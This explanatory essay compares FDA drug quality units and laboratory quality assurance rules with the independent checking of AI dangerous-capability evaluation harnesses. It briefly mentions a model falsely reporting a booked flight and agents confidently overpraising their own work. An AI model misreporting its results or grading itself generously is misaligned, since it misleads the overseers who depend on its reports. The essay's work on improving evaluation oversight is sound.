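# Independent quality units as a model for checking AI evaluations

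## What is a quality unit, and what is an evaluation harness?

A quality unit is the part of a drug manufacturer that has authority to approve or reject materials, procedures and finished products. US manufacturers must have one under the current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) rules, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. The unit's staff decide whether drugs that other people have made may go to patients.

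AI companies face a similar decision when they consider releasing a new model. Before release, the company's own staff, or the staff of a government safety institute, test whether the model can do dangerous things, such as break into computer systems. Such a test is called an evaluation. The evaluation harness is everything that turns the model's behaviour into a reported result: the tasks, prompts, tools, test environment, scoring code and analysis. The same people often build the harness, run it and vouch for the result, an arrangement that drug regulators would not normally accept for a batch of tablets.

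### How a batch of tablets gets released

Production starts with deliveries. A manufacturer must withhold each incoming lot from use until someone has sampled it, according to *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the federal regulations. Production staff then weigh, mix and press the ingredients into tablets, following a written procedure and filling in a record as they go.

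Quality control staff take samples from the finished batch and test them in a laboratory. The eCFR's *Testing and release for distribution* requires them to confirm before release that the batch meets its specifications, including the identity and strength of each active ingredient. A written plan fixes the sampling method and the number of units to test, so staff cannot change the number after seeing the first results. Quality assurance staff read the production record to check whether the operators used the approved ingredients in the approved order, and whether anything in the record lacks an explanation. Someone has to investigate any departure from the approved procedure, called a deviation, before the batch can proceed. The quality unit then releases or rejects the batch. The company may reprocess a rejected batch, but the reprocessed tablets have to meet the standards too.

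Quality control and quality assurance are two parts of a quality unit's job. FDA's *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations* (2006) describes this split as common industry practice. Quality control means assessing materials and products and deciding whether each batch is acceptable. Quality assurance means approving procedures, reviewing records, auditing and looking for trends. FDA uses "quality unit" to cover both, though the regulation itself uses the older term "quality control unit".

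The second half is needed even after the laboratory has tested the tablets, because testing usually destroys the sample. The laboratory therefore sees only a small fraction of a batch and will probably miss a fault that affects one tablet in ten thousand. FDA says manufacturers should build quality into the product and should not rely on testing alone. The agency also warns against production staff leaving quality to the quality unit, because building a good product remains their daily responsibility.

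The quality unit does not have to do the laboratory work itself. FDA's *Q7 Good Manufacturing Practice Guidance for Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients* (2018), a Q&A for makers of active drug ingredients, uses "quality control" to refer to activities rather than a department. Other departments may run the tests, but the quality unit must oversee the testing and its results, and it still decides on release.

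### What it means to validate a test

A test on a drug tablet is useful only if the test works. Validation is documented evidence that a process, method or computer system does what it is meant to do, judged against criteria set beforehand.

Suppose a tablet should contain 100 milligrams of a painkiller, and a laboratory has a new method for measuring the amount. Before the laboratory uses the method on real batches, an analyst prepares samples with known contents of 80, 100 and 120 milligrams. The laboratory has already written down that each reading must fall within 2% of the true amount. The analyst also measures a tablet made only of filler, which should show no painkiller, and finds the smallest amount the method can detect. A colleague repeats the work on another day. If the readings meet the written limits, the laboratory has evidence that the method works, but if the 120-milligram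 sample comes out at 100, the method is unfit for use.

These checks correspond roughly to the four properties that the eCFR requires manufacturers to establish for their test methods: accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and reproducibility. The laboratory rules printed alongside the Code of Federal Regulations' *Testing and release for distribution* (2019) also require staff to calibrate their instruments at suitable intervals and prohibit them from using any instrument that fails its specifications.

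Even a method with a good reputation needs to be checked. One example comes from the rules for PET drugs, the radioactive compounds that doctors use in one kind of body scan. The eCFR's *What controls and acceptance criteria must I have* requires a manufacturer that adopts an established procedure from an official compendium to first verify that it works "under the conditions of actual use".

Validation covers manufacturing processes as well as laboratory tests, and FDA describes its approach to validating these processes in *Process Validation* (2011). For example, when a plant switches a machine from one product to another, traces of the old product can contaminate the new one. Until the company has validated its cleaning process, FDA expects both a visual inspection and a chemical analysis at each changeover. Once the company has shown that the process reliably removes residues, it can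 reduce routine monitoring to visual inspection, with chemical analysis at intervals that depend on the risk.

### Taking an evaluation harness apart

Now imagine a company that wants to know whether its new AI model can break into badly defended servers.

The company needs tasks, so an engineer sets up 50 practice servers and hides a file on each one with a secret string of letters and digits in it. The model completes a task if it recovers the string. It gets a prompt with instructions for doing the task and submitting its answer, and tools, such as a command line, that let it act. The model works in a test environment, a set of isolated machines that should start clean for every attempt, because leftover files or a shortage of memory can lower or raise scores for reasons unrelated to the model.

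"Harness" also has a narrower meaning that is easy to confuse with the broader one. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, separates the evaluation harness, which runs tasks and grades them, from the agent harness, which passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. Both affect the score. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a restrictive agent harness can artificially cap a model's performance, leading readers to mistake a limit of the software for a limit of the model. Settings matter too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells outside evaluators to document how much reasoning effort the model used, whether its safeguards were on and which provider served it. Ten governmental members of the network,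 including the US, the UK and the EU, produced this advice.

The scoring code, or grader, determines whether an attempt succeeded. It may be ordinary software that compares two strings, or another language model that marks answers against a rubric. When a language model does the marking, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to compare a sample of the marks with human judgements. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. For example, a model may report that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists in the database, and a grader that reads only the report will wrongly mark the attempt as a success.

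Finally, someone has to turn the verdicts into a number, and how they do this analysis can change the result a great deal. If a model succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task and gets three independent tries, the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The first figure is more relevant to a customer who needs the model to work every time, and the second to an attacker, who can fail twice and try again.

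The chain ends with a sentence in a published report, such as "the model showed little ability to attack servers unaided". Most readers will see only that sentence, which depends on every part of the harness.

### How a dangerous ability can disappear

Suppose the imaginary company's scoring code has one small fault. The code converts each answer to lower case before comparing it with the stored string, a common way to forgive harmless differences in typing, but the engineer forgot to convert the stored strings as well. Of the 50 strings, 46 contain a capital letter, so no answer can match on the corresponding servers.

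The model recovers 30 of the 50 strings, but the code counts only the two that come from the four servers whose strings have no capitals. The company therefore reports a success rate of 4% when the true rate is 60%.

Nothing crashes, and no warning appears. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that bugs can affect results in ways that are not immediately visible in aggregate statistics, and in this case the statistics look respectable. A standard 95% confidence interval for two successes out of 50 is about 1% to 13%. But the interval accounts only for chance and assumes that each verdict is correct. Grading the same answers again would give 4% again. The engineer was not obviously careless. Before the launch, they typed in a trial string, "abc123", saw the code accept it, and moved on.

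A check much like the laboratory's known samples would have exposed the fault. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a study of coding agents, admitted a test environment only if the grader passed a known correct solution, failed the unsolved starting state, and gave the same verdict on repeated grading. The imaginary company's code meets the last two conditions but not the first, because it rejects 46 known correct solutions. These checks don't catch everything. A full disk still caused 85 grader errors in the study's first full grading pass, but those errors were visible, and the researchers could regrade the affected results.

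Practice of this sort is not yet standard in AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The vocabulary is also unsettled. When NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), open for comment until October 6, it was still asking how people define testing, evaluation, verification and validation for AI. In drug manufacturing, decades of regulation have established what it means to validate a method.

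### Builders, runners and checkers

Any evaluation involves three roles. Builders make the harness. They write the tasks and the scoring code and choose the analysis. Runners operate the harness on a particular model, keep the logs and record any deviation from the plan. Checkers decide whether anyone may rely on the result.

In a small team, one person may well fill all three roles. The checker's role is the easiest to lose, because it leaves no product. A checker works from acceptance criteria, which are conditions written before the test, such as "the scoring code accepts the correct string on all 50 servers", and can refuse the result if the harness does not meet them. The nearest custom in AI evaluation is preregistration, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports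 before work on the model begins. Its definition does not specify who should give the approval, which is the central question for a quality unit.

One reason to keep the checker separate from the builder is that the builder may want a particular answer. If a low score on the server test allows the company to launch on time, everyone whose bonus or reputation depends on the launch has a reason to like 4%. A researcher at a safety institute may have the opposite incentive, since an alarming finding may get more attention than a dull one. FDA gives conflicts of interest as a reason for the drug rule, explaining that the quality unit is independent to "prevent any conflict of interest and ensure unbiased decision-making", and that the person who makes the final decision on a batch should have no responsibilities for production.

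The incentive can distort results even without fraud. Evaluations involve a lot of debugging, and teams tend to stop looking for bugs and write up the result once they get a number they like. Anthropic advises engineers that when a model fails a task on all of many attempts, the task is probably broken. That advice is sensible for a company that hopes for high scores, but in a test for a dangerous ability, a score near zero is good news, so fewer people will want to question it.

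The other reason is the builder's blind spot, which would remain even if nobody's pay depended on the result. Honesty doesn't correct it, because honesty only keeps people from saying what they know to be false, and the engineer who wrote the faulty scoring code sincerely believed it worked. The engineer had tested the code, but with a string they chose themselves. Someone who doesn't think of capital letters while writing a program is unlikely to think of them while testing it. More effort from the same person would mostly have produced more strings like "abc123".

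Task descriptions have a similar problem. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the faults in tasks into unclear prompts, tests that check the wrong thing, and environments that block what the prompt requires. The central criterion in its rubric is whether a competent developer could reliably produce a passing solution from the prompt alone. The task's builder is badly placed to judge this because they cannot read the prompt without knowing what the scoring code requires. A missing instruction will seem to them too obvious to mention. Models add to the difficulty by regularly finding valid solutions that the test's designers did not anticipate.

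It is harder to say how often this happens. Anthropic reports that even sophisticated teams miss faults in grading and task design, and describes one benchmark on which a model's score more than doubled after fixes to the test and a switch to a less constrained scaffold. This is practitioners' experience, not a controlled comparison of builders with outside checkers, so it is better evidence that the blind spot exists than of how large it is.

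Giving the work to an AI system may not remove the problem. A coding agent wrote the grading software for *Harness or Model?* to the lead researcher's specification, so a builder may now be a model. In a separate post on harness design, Anthropic reports that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a human finds it mediocre, especially on subjective tasks such as design.

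Because of this blind spot, a checker from another department who reruns the engineer's own tests will see "abc123" pass and will sign the form. To find the fault, the checker has to start from the description of what the harness should measure and write new tests without copying the engineer's.

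## What do FDA rules require of the quality unit, and where does its independence come from?

Federal regulation 21 CFR 211.22 requires US drug manufacturers to have a quality unit. This requirement is part of the current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) rules. Under federal law, a drug is "adulterated" if its maker did not follow CGMP, even if nobody can find anything wrong with the drug itself.

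The wording dates from 1978. FDA had published a draft two years earlier, and 168 respondents sent about 2,000 pages of comments, including complaints that the draft interfered with management's right to organise a company as it saw fit. FDA answered them in the preamble to the final rule, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*. The preamble is not part of the binding text, so these answers are closer to guidance, but they are still the best evidence of what FDA meant.

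### The four paragraphs

Paragraph (a) of the eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives the unit its main power, which is to approve or reject ingredients, containers, packaging, labels, half-finished material and finished drugs. The unit can also review production records to make sure that no errors occurred, or that any errors were fully investigated.

FDA explained in 1978 that a company does not have to destroy material the quality unit rejects. The company may reprocess it, return it to the supplier, or use it for something else. But a separate section of the rules requires the quality unit to approve any reprocessing, so the production department can't rework a failed batch and resubmit it on its own.

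The same paragraph makes the unit responsible for drugs that another company manufactures under contract. Some commenters wanted the contractor to release these drugs itself, with a certificate showing they met specifications. FDA refused because the contractor only performs a service, and the owner of the drug should answer for its release. The agency still takes this view. Its *Contract Manufacturing Arrangements for Drugs* (2016) says the two companies can divide the work in a written agreement but cannot use it to hand over their legal duties.

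Paragraph (b) requires the company to make adequate laboratories available to the unit. Without them, the unit would have authority to reject bad batches but couldn't tell which batches were bad. The company may hire an outside laboratory, provided it checks that the laboratory is qualified and does the work properly.

Paragraph (c) gives the unit the power to approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. FDA explained that paragraph (a) concerns production itself, while (c) covers what happens before production starts. One company worried that its operators would need permission for every small adjustment to a machine. FDA replied that they would not, as long as the quality unit had already reviewed the procedure for making them.

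Paragraph (d) requires the company to put the unit's responsibilities and procedures in writing and to follow them. When FDA argued for written procedures in general, it said that it is not enough for employees to "know their jobs", because a key person may be away without warning and the substitute may have less experience.

Section 211.22 does not contain the words "independent" or "validation". People who cite it as the source of an "independent quality unit that approves validation" are combining it with other texts, which differ in legal force. Regulations bind companies. Guidance describes FDA's current thinking, and a company may take another approach if it satisfies the law. Warning letters are an enforcement practice that shows how FDA applies the regulations to a particular company.

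### Where the independence comes from

The binding definition of a quality unit, in the eCFR's *Definitions*, is "any person or organizational element designated by the firm" to be responsible for quality control. On its own, this definition does not require independence and would let a company designate its production manager.

Before the rule became final, one commenter argued that the draft allowed a company to place the quality unit under another department, including production, and that this would be a conflict of interest. FDA disagreed. It said the rules did not subordinate the unit's authority to any other unit, but also did not dictate how a company should organise itself. They simply required the unit to have "final responsibility for certain actions in the manufacturing process".

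So the independence FDA described in 1978 consists mainly of the quality unit's power to make the final decision. If the unit rejects a batch, a production manager cannot release it. But section 211.22 does not cover who hires the head of quality, who sets their pay or, apart from the requirement for laboratories, who decides the unit's budget. Under its text, the head of quality could report to an executive whose bonus depends on output, as long as that executive could not overturn a rejection. That seems a weakness, because a boss can pressure people without formally overruling them.

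The rules offer some indirect protection. The eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978) requires companies to have procedures for notifying their responsible officials in writing of recalls, certain investigations and FDA's inspection findings. This makes it harder for a middle manager to keep bad news from the company's leaders.

The regulations define manufacturing to include testing and quality control, and a commenter thought this conflicted with the idea of independent responsibility for the two functions. FDA replied in 1978 that quality control and manufacturing can both be part of producing drugs "and still be independent". In other words, the quality unit can be independent while belonging to the same company as manufacturing and working towards the same product.

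FDA was more direct in its 2006 guidance on quality systems, where it wrote that the development, manufacturing and quality units are "normally expected" to remain independent. This separates quality from the people who design a product as well as from those who make it. FDA also described quality departments as normally having equal standing with other departments, which partly addresses the worry about pressure from above. But the guidance is not binding, and "normally" leaves room for exceptions.

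The phrase "independent from production" comes from Q7, a guideline for makers of active ingredients from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body in which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. Q7 and the official answers to questions about it, which Europe's medicines agency (EMA) published in *ICH guideline Q7 on good manufacturing practice for active pharmaceutical ingredients* (2015), are also guidance. FDA's advice to keep the person who releases a batch out of production comes from those answers. The trade publication FDAnews reported that the answers also call for contract manufacturers to have an independent quality unit. An ingredient can therefore go through two quality units, the contractor's and the owner's.

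FDA's binding rule for laboratory studies does require separation (21 CFR 58.35). In the manufacturing rules, the word "independently" describes checks on individual tasks. For example, one person must prepare and sign the master production record, the full recipe for a drug, and a second person must independently check and sign it (eCFR). The second person doesn't have to come from the quality unit.

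FDA said that these second-person checks exist to verify that someone performed the work and to guard against human error. Some commenters had suggested that checking with a different instrument would sometimes catch more errors than having a second person use the same one. FDA saw merit in the idea and encouraged it, but decided that requiring a second instrument would cost too much, and relied instead on its separate rules for calibrating equipment. The commenters had a good point, because if a scale reads 5% too high, a second person who weighs the powder on it will confirm the wrong weight. In the same way, a colleague who types in "abc123" again will confirm that the faulty scoring code works.

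### Where validation comes from

Validation has a firmer legal basis, because several binding sections of the eCFR require it. Companies must validate the performance of any manufacturing process that may cause a drug to vary, and every drug sterilisation process. They must also show that their test methods work. If they rely on a supplier's test results for an ingredient, they must validate those results at suitable intervals and run at least one identity test of their own.

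The quality unit has a role in every validation because it must approve the documents a company needs to validate a process properly, though none of these requirements explicitly puts it in charge of validation. Under section 211.100(a), the departments concerned draft, review and approve written procedures for production and process control, and the quality unit then reviews and approves them too. Section 211.160(a) requires similar steps for laboratory specifications, sampling plans and test procedures.

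FDA enforces the rules according to this reading. A trade article, *Tasks of Quality Control Unit during Validations*, describes a warning letter to the company Skyless, in which FDA cited section 211.22 and criticised the quality unit for failing to ensure that the company's drugs met CGMP. FDA expected written procedures showing that the unit had authority to review and approve work that affects quality. It counted process monitoring as part of that work and faulted the company for not continually checking that its processes still performed as they should.

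Skyless used the same equipment for several products, and the letter also asked for cleaning procedures that the company had validated and the quality unit had approved. FDA wanted the validation programme to focus on the worst cases, such as the most toxic drugs, the drugs that dissolve least well in the cleaning agent, and the hardest-to-reach parts of the equipment. The letter shows that FDA will hold a quality unit responsible for missing validation work even though section 211.22 doesn't mention validation, but one letter can't show how often FDA makes this criticism.

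### One validation from draft to signature

Suppose a company makes painkiller tablets with 100 milligrams of active ingredient each and buys a larger mixer. If the new mixer leaves lumps, some patients will get too much painkiller and others too little. So the company has to validate the mixing process before it sells tablets made with the new mixer.

A development scientist drafts the plan, usually called a protocol, with help from an engineer who knows the machine. Under the protocol, operators mix the powder for 20 minutes and take ten samples from different parts of the mixer. The acceptance criterion is that every sample from three consecutive batches must contain between 95% and 105% of the intended amount of painkiller. The laboratory drafts the procedure for testing the samples.

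The heads of development, engineering and production review the protocol and sign it. Then it goes to the quality unit, which can refuse to sign it. A reviewer might notice that none of the ten samples comes from the corner under the blades, where powder tends to collect. The reviewer sends the protocol back instead of redesigning the sampling, the scientist adds the corner to the sampling plan, and the unit signs the new version. The unit signs before the first batch is made, so nobody can adjust the limits to fit the results.

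Production operators run the three batches and must record each step as they perform it. When an operator adds an ingredient by hand, a second person verifies the addition. The laboratory tests the samples.

During the second batch, the mixer stops for four minutes, and one sample later comes out at 107%. The stop is a deviation, so someone must record and justify it. The company must thoroughly investigate the high reading, because the eCFR's *Production record review* requires this for any unexplained discrepancy or failure to meet a specification. The investigation must extend to other batches that may have the same problem, and the company must record its conclusions and follow-up.

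The regulation doesn't specify who investigates. FDA's 2006 guidance lists investigating unexplained discrepancies among the quality unit's responsibilities, but an engineer is more likely to know why a mixer stops. It makes sense for the engineer to look for the cause and the quality unit to decide whether the investigation is complete. Here the engineer finds a faulty switch and blames it for the high sample. The quality unit asks whether the switch also failed during the first batch, which passed. The engineer checks the machine's log and finds that the switch did not fail during that batch.

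The company replaces the switch and runs three new batches, which all pass. The scientist writes a report that compares the results with the criteria and includes the failed batch. The department heads sign it, and the quality unit then approves or rejects the mixing procedure for routine use. If it approves the procedure, the unit still has to review the production records of every later batch before release.

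The quality unit's staff did not mix the powder or design the tests, but the new process could not have gone into use without their signature. An obvious weakness is that the check depends on what the reviewer knows. If the reviewer had not known that powder collects under the blades, they would have signed the first protocol, and the validation might have passed despite lumps in the corner.

Section 211.68 of the eCFR allows companies to use computers and other automated equipment for part of this work if they routinely check the equipment under a written programme. Only authorised staff may change master records, and the company must check a system's inputs and outputs for accuracy, more often if the system is complex or unreliable. The section does not name the quality unit as the approver, so the unit's authority comes from its general power over procedures that affect the drug, which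 would normally include the checking programme.

The same rules let a machine perform certain tasks that would otherwise need one person to do them and another to check them, such as adding an ingredient or calculating how much product a batch should yield. A person must still check the machine's work.

### What the unit should not do, and when one person may do everything

The 1976 draft defined the quality unit as the people who "perform" quality control duties. Companies objected that the unit would duplicate the work of engineers and scientists who understood it better. FDA agreed and changed "perform" to "be responsible for" in the final rule. If the expertise lies in another department, the quality unit's job is to make sure the company has used it. For instance, a shipping department may choose the packaging specifications, while the quality unit is responsible for testing the packaging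 against them. FDA repeated in 2006 that the unit should not take on the responsibilities of manufacturing staff, engineers or development scientists.

FDA's stated reason for the limit in 1978 was expertise, but the limit also protects the unit's judgement. If the quality unit had designed the mixing process, it would be approving its own work and would have the same blind spots as any other designer. The drawback is that reviewers may know less than the people whose work they review, and may approve whatever the engineers submit. FDA tries to reduce this risk by recommending in its guidance that companies select quality staff for their scientific and technical understanding and their knowledge of the product and process.

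A small company may not have enough people to keep the roles apart. FDA's newer rule for medical gases, such as hospital oxygen, addresses this directly. The eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality unit* repeats the four paragraphs of section 211.22 almost word for word, with the modern term "quality unit" in place of "quality control unit". It adds a fifth paragraph that allows quality staff to do other jobs if the company has written controls to keep those jobs separate from their quality work. The other jobs must not interfere with the unit's responsibilities or subordinate them to another unit. FDA gave the same assurance about subordination for ordinary drugs in 1978, but only in the preamble. The medical gas rule includes it in the binding text, although it still doesn't use the word "independent".

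Ordinary drug manufacturers have a looser exception, because FDA accepted that one person could serve as the whole quality unit in a very small operation. Many small companies had opposed the 1978 rules, arguing that a firm with few products and few staff did not need formal quality control. FDA rejected this argument, saying that in its experience inadequate quality control was often responsible for poor drugs at both large and small firms. It gave small firms no special exemption, though any company can petition for a variance from a requirement it cannot reasonably meet.

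That left open whether the same person could also make the drug. FDA's 2006 guidance allows this "in very limited circumstances". Whoever holds both jobs remains responsible for applying every control and for checking the finished work against the product's quality standards. FDA recommends that another qualified person, who is not involved in production, also review the quality unit's activities periodically. The guidance does not set a maximum number of employees for firms that use the exception or an interval for the reviews.

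The exception is hard to reconcile with Q7, under which the person who releases a batch should have no production duties. Both texts are guidance, and they cover different products, so a company that makes only finished tablets can follow FDA's version. But the periodic review is a weaker safeguard than a separate quality unit, because the reviewer may arrive months after the company has sold a batch. The reviewer can find a pattern of bad decisions and stop it from continuing, but patients may already have taken the tablets.

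## Which part of an AI lab corresponds to production, and which to the quality unit?

AI labs do not have departments called production and quality, so anyone copying the drug industry's arrangement must first decide which teams fill those roles. One option is to treat model training as production and the evaluation team as the quality unit, but then no one checks the harness, the software that runs the evaluations. Another is to treat the evaluation team as production and have a separate group check its work, including the harness.

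### Training as production

The more obvious mapping treats the model as the batch of tablets, the people who train it as the production department, and the evaluation team as the quality unit. The evaluation team fits that role because it tests something that other people made, and the company uses its results to decide on release.

The team that trains a model corresponds to production, and the team that evaluates it corresponds to the quality unit. People who have spent months training a model want to see it released, so they shouldn't judge whether it is dangerous. If the company gives the evaluation team its own manager and lets it block a release, the team has roughly the power that section 211.22 gives a drug quality unit.

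But an evaluation team entirely independent of the training team could still use the imaginary company's faulty scoring code and report 4% instead of 60%. The company would appear to have followed the drug industry's example, but it would release the model without anyone having checked the harness.

A drug plant has another layer of checking. The laboratory that tests the tablets usually belongs to the quality unit, as part of quality control, but the unit must still approve its test procedures. If the unit is split in the usual way into quality control and quality assurance, assurance would normally give this approval. Assurance's role here is inferred from the binding rules, because FDA's 2006 guidance mentions only production and maintenance procedures when it describes what assurance approves.

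An AI evaluation team therefore corresponds to the drug plant's laboratory. Calling the team "the quality unit" leaves out the people who check the laboratory.

### The evaluation team as production

The other mapping treats the evaluation team as production and evidence as its product. The harness is the manufacturing process, and each reported result is a batch. Another group, acting as the quality unit, reviews the harness before the run, reads the records afterwards, and approves or rejects the result.

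A very similar question came up in 1979, when FDA held briefings on new rules for laboratories that study the safety of drugs. Someone asked how the rules applied when the laboratory was itself a quality assurance unit. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings, Post Conference Report* (1979) answers that a quality assurance unit that conducts studies should make separate provision for checking them. So a team that produces data needs a checker even if its usual job is checking other people's work.

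Under this mapping, the imaginary company's scoring code would have had to pass a review before the model made its first attempt.

However, when the checker rejects a result, the company still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, whereas a rejected batch of tablets never reaches patients. The checker has to judge a result by how the team obtained it, not by whether it is high or low, or the company could use the checker to get rid of alarming findings. The company also needs a rule for what to do with the model until it has a valid result. A sensible default is to hold the model back, as a drug plant holds back ingredients until someone has tested them.

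Sharing the work among several organisations does not necessarily create a checker. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who did what in three joint testing exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that they ran a model. The paper distinguishes contributing tasks from setting the framework, which includes the metrics, automated scorers and analysis. An institute that only contributes tasks has no authority to reject a bad scorer.

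The procedure in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) comes closer to quality assurance. Before building an evaluation for the repository, volunteers write a plan that covers the scoring and how they will verify it, and a manager reviews the plan. They then work in pairs and check each other's code on part of the data. But the same manager oversees their work, so the person who approves the plan is not independent of the people who carry it out.

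The drug manufacturing rules don't settle how independent an evaluation's checker should be of its builder. The split between building and checking evaluations resembles the split between quality control and quality assurance, which belong to the same unit. In its guidance, FDA expects both functions to be independent of production and development, but doesn't expect them to be independent of each other.

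### A quality unit for data

A different set of FDA rules, the good laboratory practice (GLP) rules finalised in 1978, does put the independence in the right place. These rules cover laboratories that study the safety of new drugs in animals, for example by feeding a drug to rats for two years. The laboratory's product is data. FDA (1984) explained that its inspectors had found problems in how toxicology laboratories conducted studies.

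Section 58.35 requires each laboratory to have a quality assurance unit. For any given study, the unit must be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who direct and conduct it, according to FDA's *Organization & Personnel*. This independence requirement is in the binding text, unlike the one for a drug plant's quality unit.

The separation applies to one study at a time. FDA's *1981 Questions & Answers* (1981) explains that people may check a colleague's study, but not any part of a study they work on. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987) adds that the quality unit does not have to be a separate entity or have permanent staff. It must report to managers with the authority to correct the problems it finds. A laboratory's chief executive cannot also direct a study, because the head of quality assurance would then report to the person whose work the unit was checking.

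The unit keeps a copy of the protocol and inspects the study while it is under way. It must tell the study director and management immediately about any problem likely to affect the study's integrity. It checks that nobody departed from the protocol without authorisation, and it compares the final report with the raw data. It then signs a statement, included in the report, that gives the dates on which it inspected the study and reported its findings.

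The rule does not let the unit reject anything. If the unit discovers that a technician gave some rats the wrong dose, it reports this, and management has to make sure someone corrects the problem and documents the correction. The study director still interprets the data. In a drug plant, the quality unit can refuse to release a batch.

A unit that can only report may be enough for animal studies, because scientists at FDA's headquarters later judge the science for themselves. An AI company that releases a model based on its own evaluation may have no such reviewer, so its checker would need the power to stop the company from using the result.

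Section 58.35 also doesn't require the quality unit to check whether a study's test methods work, a gap that would matter a lot in AI. FDA said in 1981 that the unit is not expected to "second-guess" a study's scientific procedures, and that the GLP rules do not cover developing chemical test methods or the trials that confirm certain methods work. A unit that did only what the rule requires would compare the imaginary company's report with its logs, find two successes out of 50 (4%) in both, and sign the statement, even though faulty code had recorded those results.

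The international version of the rules, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), partly closes this gap. It requires the study director to ensure that any computer system the study uses is validated, which would presumably include scoring code. But this makes the person in charge of the study responsible for validation, while the quality assurance staff only inspect whether the study follows the rules.

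An AI lab would do better to combine the two arrangements. It could adopt section 58.35's separation between people who produce data and people who check it, and section 211.22's power to approve or reject methods and results. This combination still faces several objections.

### AI evaluations have no agreed specification

A drug quality unit can reject a tablet that contains 80 milligrams of painkiller because the specification requires 100. No comparable document limits how good an AI model may be at breaking into servers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) states that American state and federal authorities have not yet fully established or harmonised the criteria that an AI system should meet, and that the standards and institutions for judging evaluation methods do not yet exist.

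Better standards would only partly solve the problem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose AI system, because its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited.

The best reply is that a harness can have a specification even if the model doesn't. Similarly, in toxicology the quality assurance unit checks a study against its protocol and the laboratory's written procedures, even though there is no required standard for the rats' health.

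An AI team can write similar documents. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls for teams to define a correct answer, explain why the answer key is valid, and provide readiness checks that outsiders can verify before the evaluation is used. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments with human participants, recommends defining protocol violations with examples and registering the grounds for excluding participants before the study starts. A checker could reject a result that failed any one of these conditions.

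The reply is only partly right, because nobody can prepare a model with a precisely known ability to attack servers the way an analyst can prepare a sample with exactly 100 milligrams of painkiller. The checker can confirm that the tasks are solvable and the scoring code works, and can then approve the claim that the model solved 60% of these tasks under these conditions. That approval does not establish whether a model with that score is safe to release. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that a finding apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluators examined, and that evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists for a question.

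This objection therefore shows that releasing a model is not comparable to releasing a tablet. Checking an evaluation team's data is still comparable to checking a laboratory's data, though the objection limits what the checker can approve.

### The people who could check are the builders

Someone who reviews a hacking evaluation has to know both hacking and language models, and a company may employ only three such people, all of whom built the harness. Hiring from outside may not help much. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of leading AI companies and their contractors. Many of these evaluators know one another and think about AI risks in similar ways.

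Drug safety laboratories had the same problem. In 1979, FDA acknowledged a serious shortage of trained pathologists and toxicologists. It responded by accepting people without formal certification who had adequate training and experience, but kept the requirement for independent quality assurance. FDA also allowed one person to serve as the whole quality assurance unit if the workload was not excessive.

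Because the separation applies to one study at a time, builders can check each other. The engineer who built the hacking harness could review a colleague's biology harness, and vice versa. Some commenters on the GLP rules before the 1987 revision thought people should not monitor studies similar to their own work. They had a point, since two engineers with the same training may make the same mistakes, and each may go easy on the other in the hope of a favourable review.

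FDA also said that the quality assurance staff did not have to be technical, but this is harder for an AI lab to copy. It works in toxicology because the unit takes the scientific methods as given, while an AI checker who has to approve the methods needs to understand them. Still, some of the most useful checks need little expertise. For example, almost anyone could have typed the 50 correct strings into the imaginary company's scoring code.

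A lab can also measure how good its checkers are. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from forensic science, in which laboratories mix simulated cases into an analyst's routine work without identifying them. An AI lab could plant a fault in a harness and see whether the checker finds it. The shortage of experts will probably make checking worse than it should be, but it only changes how a lab should organize the checking. A lab with few experts can still forbid people to approve their own harnesses.

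### Models change faster than drug processes

A drug company may make the same tablet the same way for years, but an AI company may replace a model before the checker has finished reading the harness code. Kalkar and colleagues say evaluators need to reassess their findings whenever a developer deploys an updated version.

Thorough checking can also be expensive. The president of a large contract laboratory told FDA in 1979 that the cost of a long rat study had risen from about $80,000 to about $250,000 in three years. He attributed half the increase to the GLP rules, or about $85,000 per study, which was more than the whole study used to cost. As the head of a regulated company, he had a motive to complain, and FDA had no estimate of its own.

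The best reply is that the harness doesn't have to change as often as the model. A drug laboratory validates a method once and uses it on many batches, and an AI lab can likewise use one approved harness on many models. The GLP rules also offer ways to save time. In 1987, FDA began to allow a single protocol to cover several substances tested by the same procedure. For studies shorter than four weeks, the quality assurance unit could inspect a random sample of the work, as long as it covered every critical phase over a series of studies and reviewed every final report.

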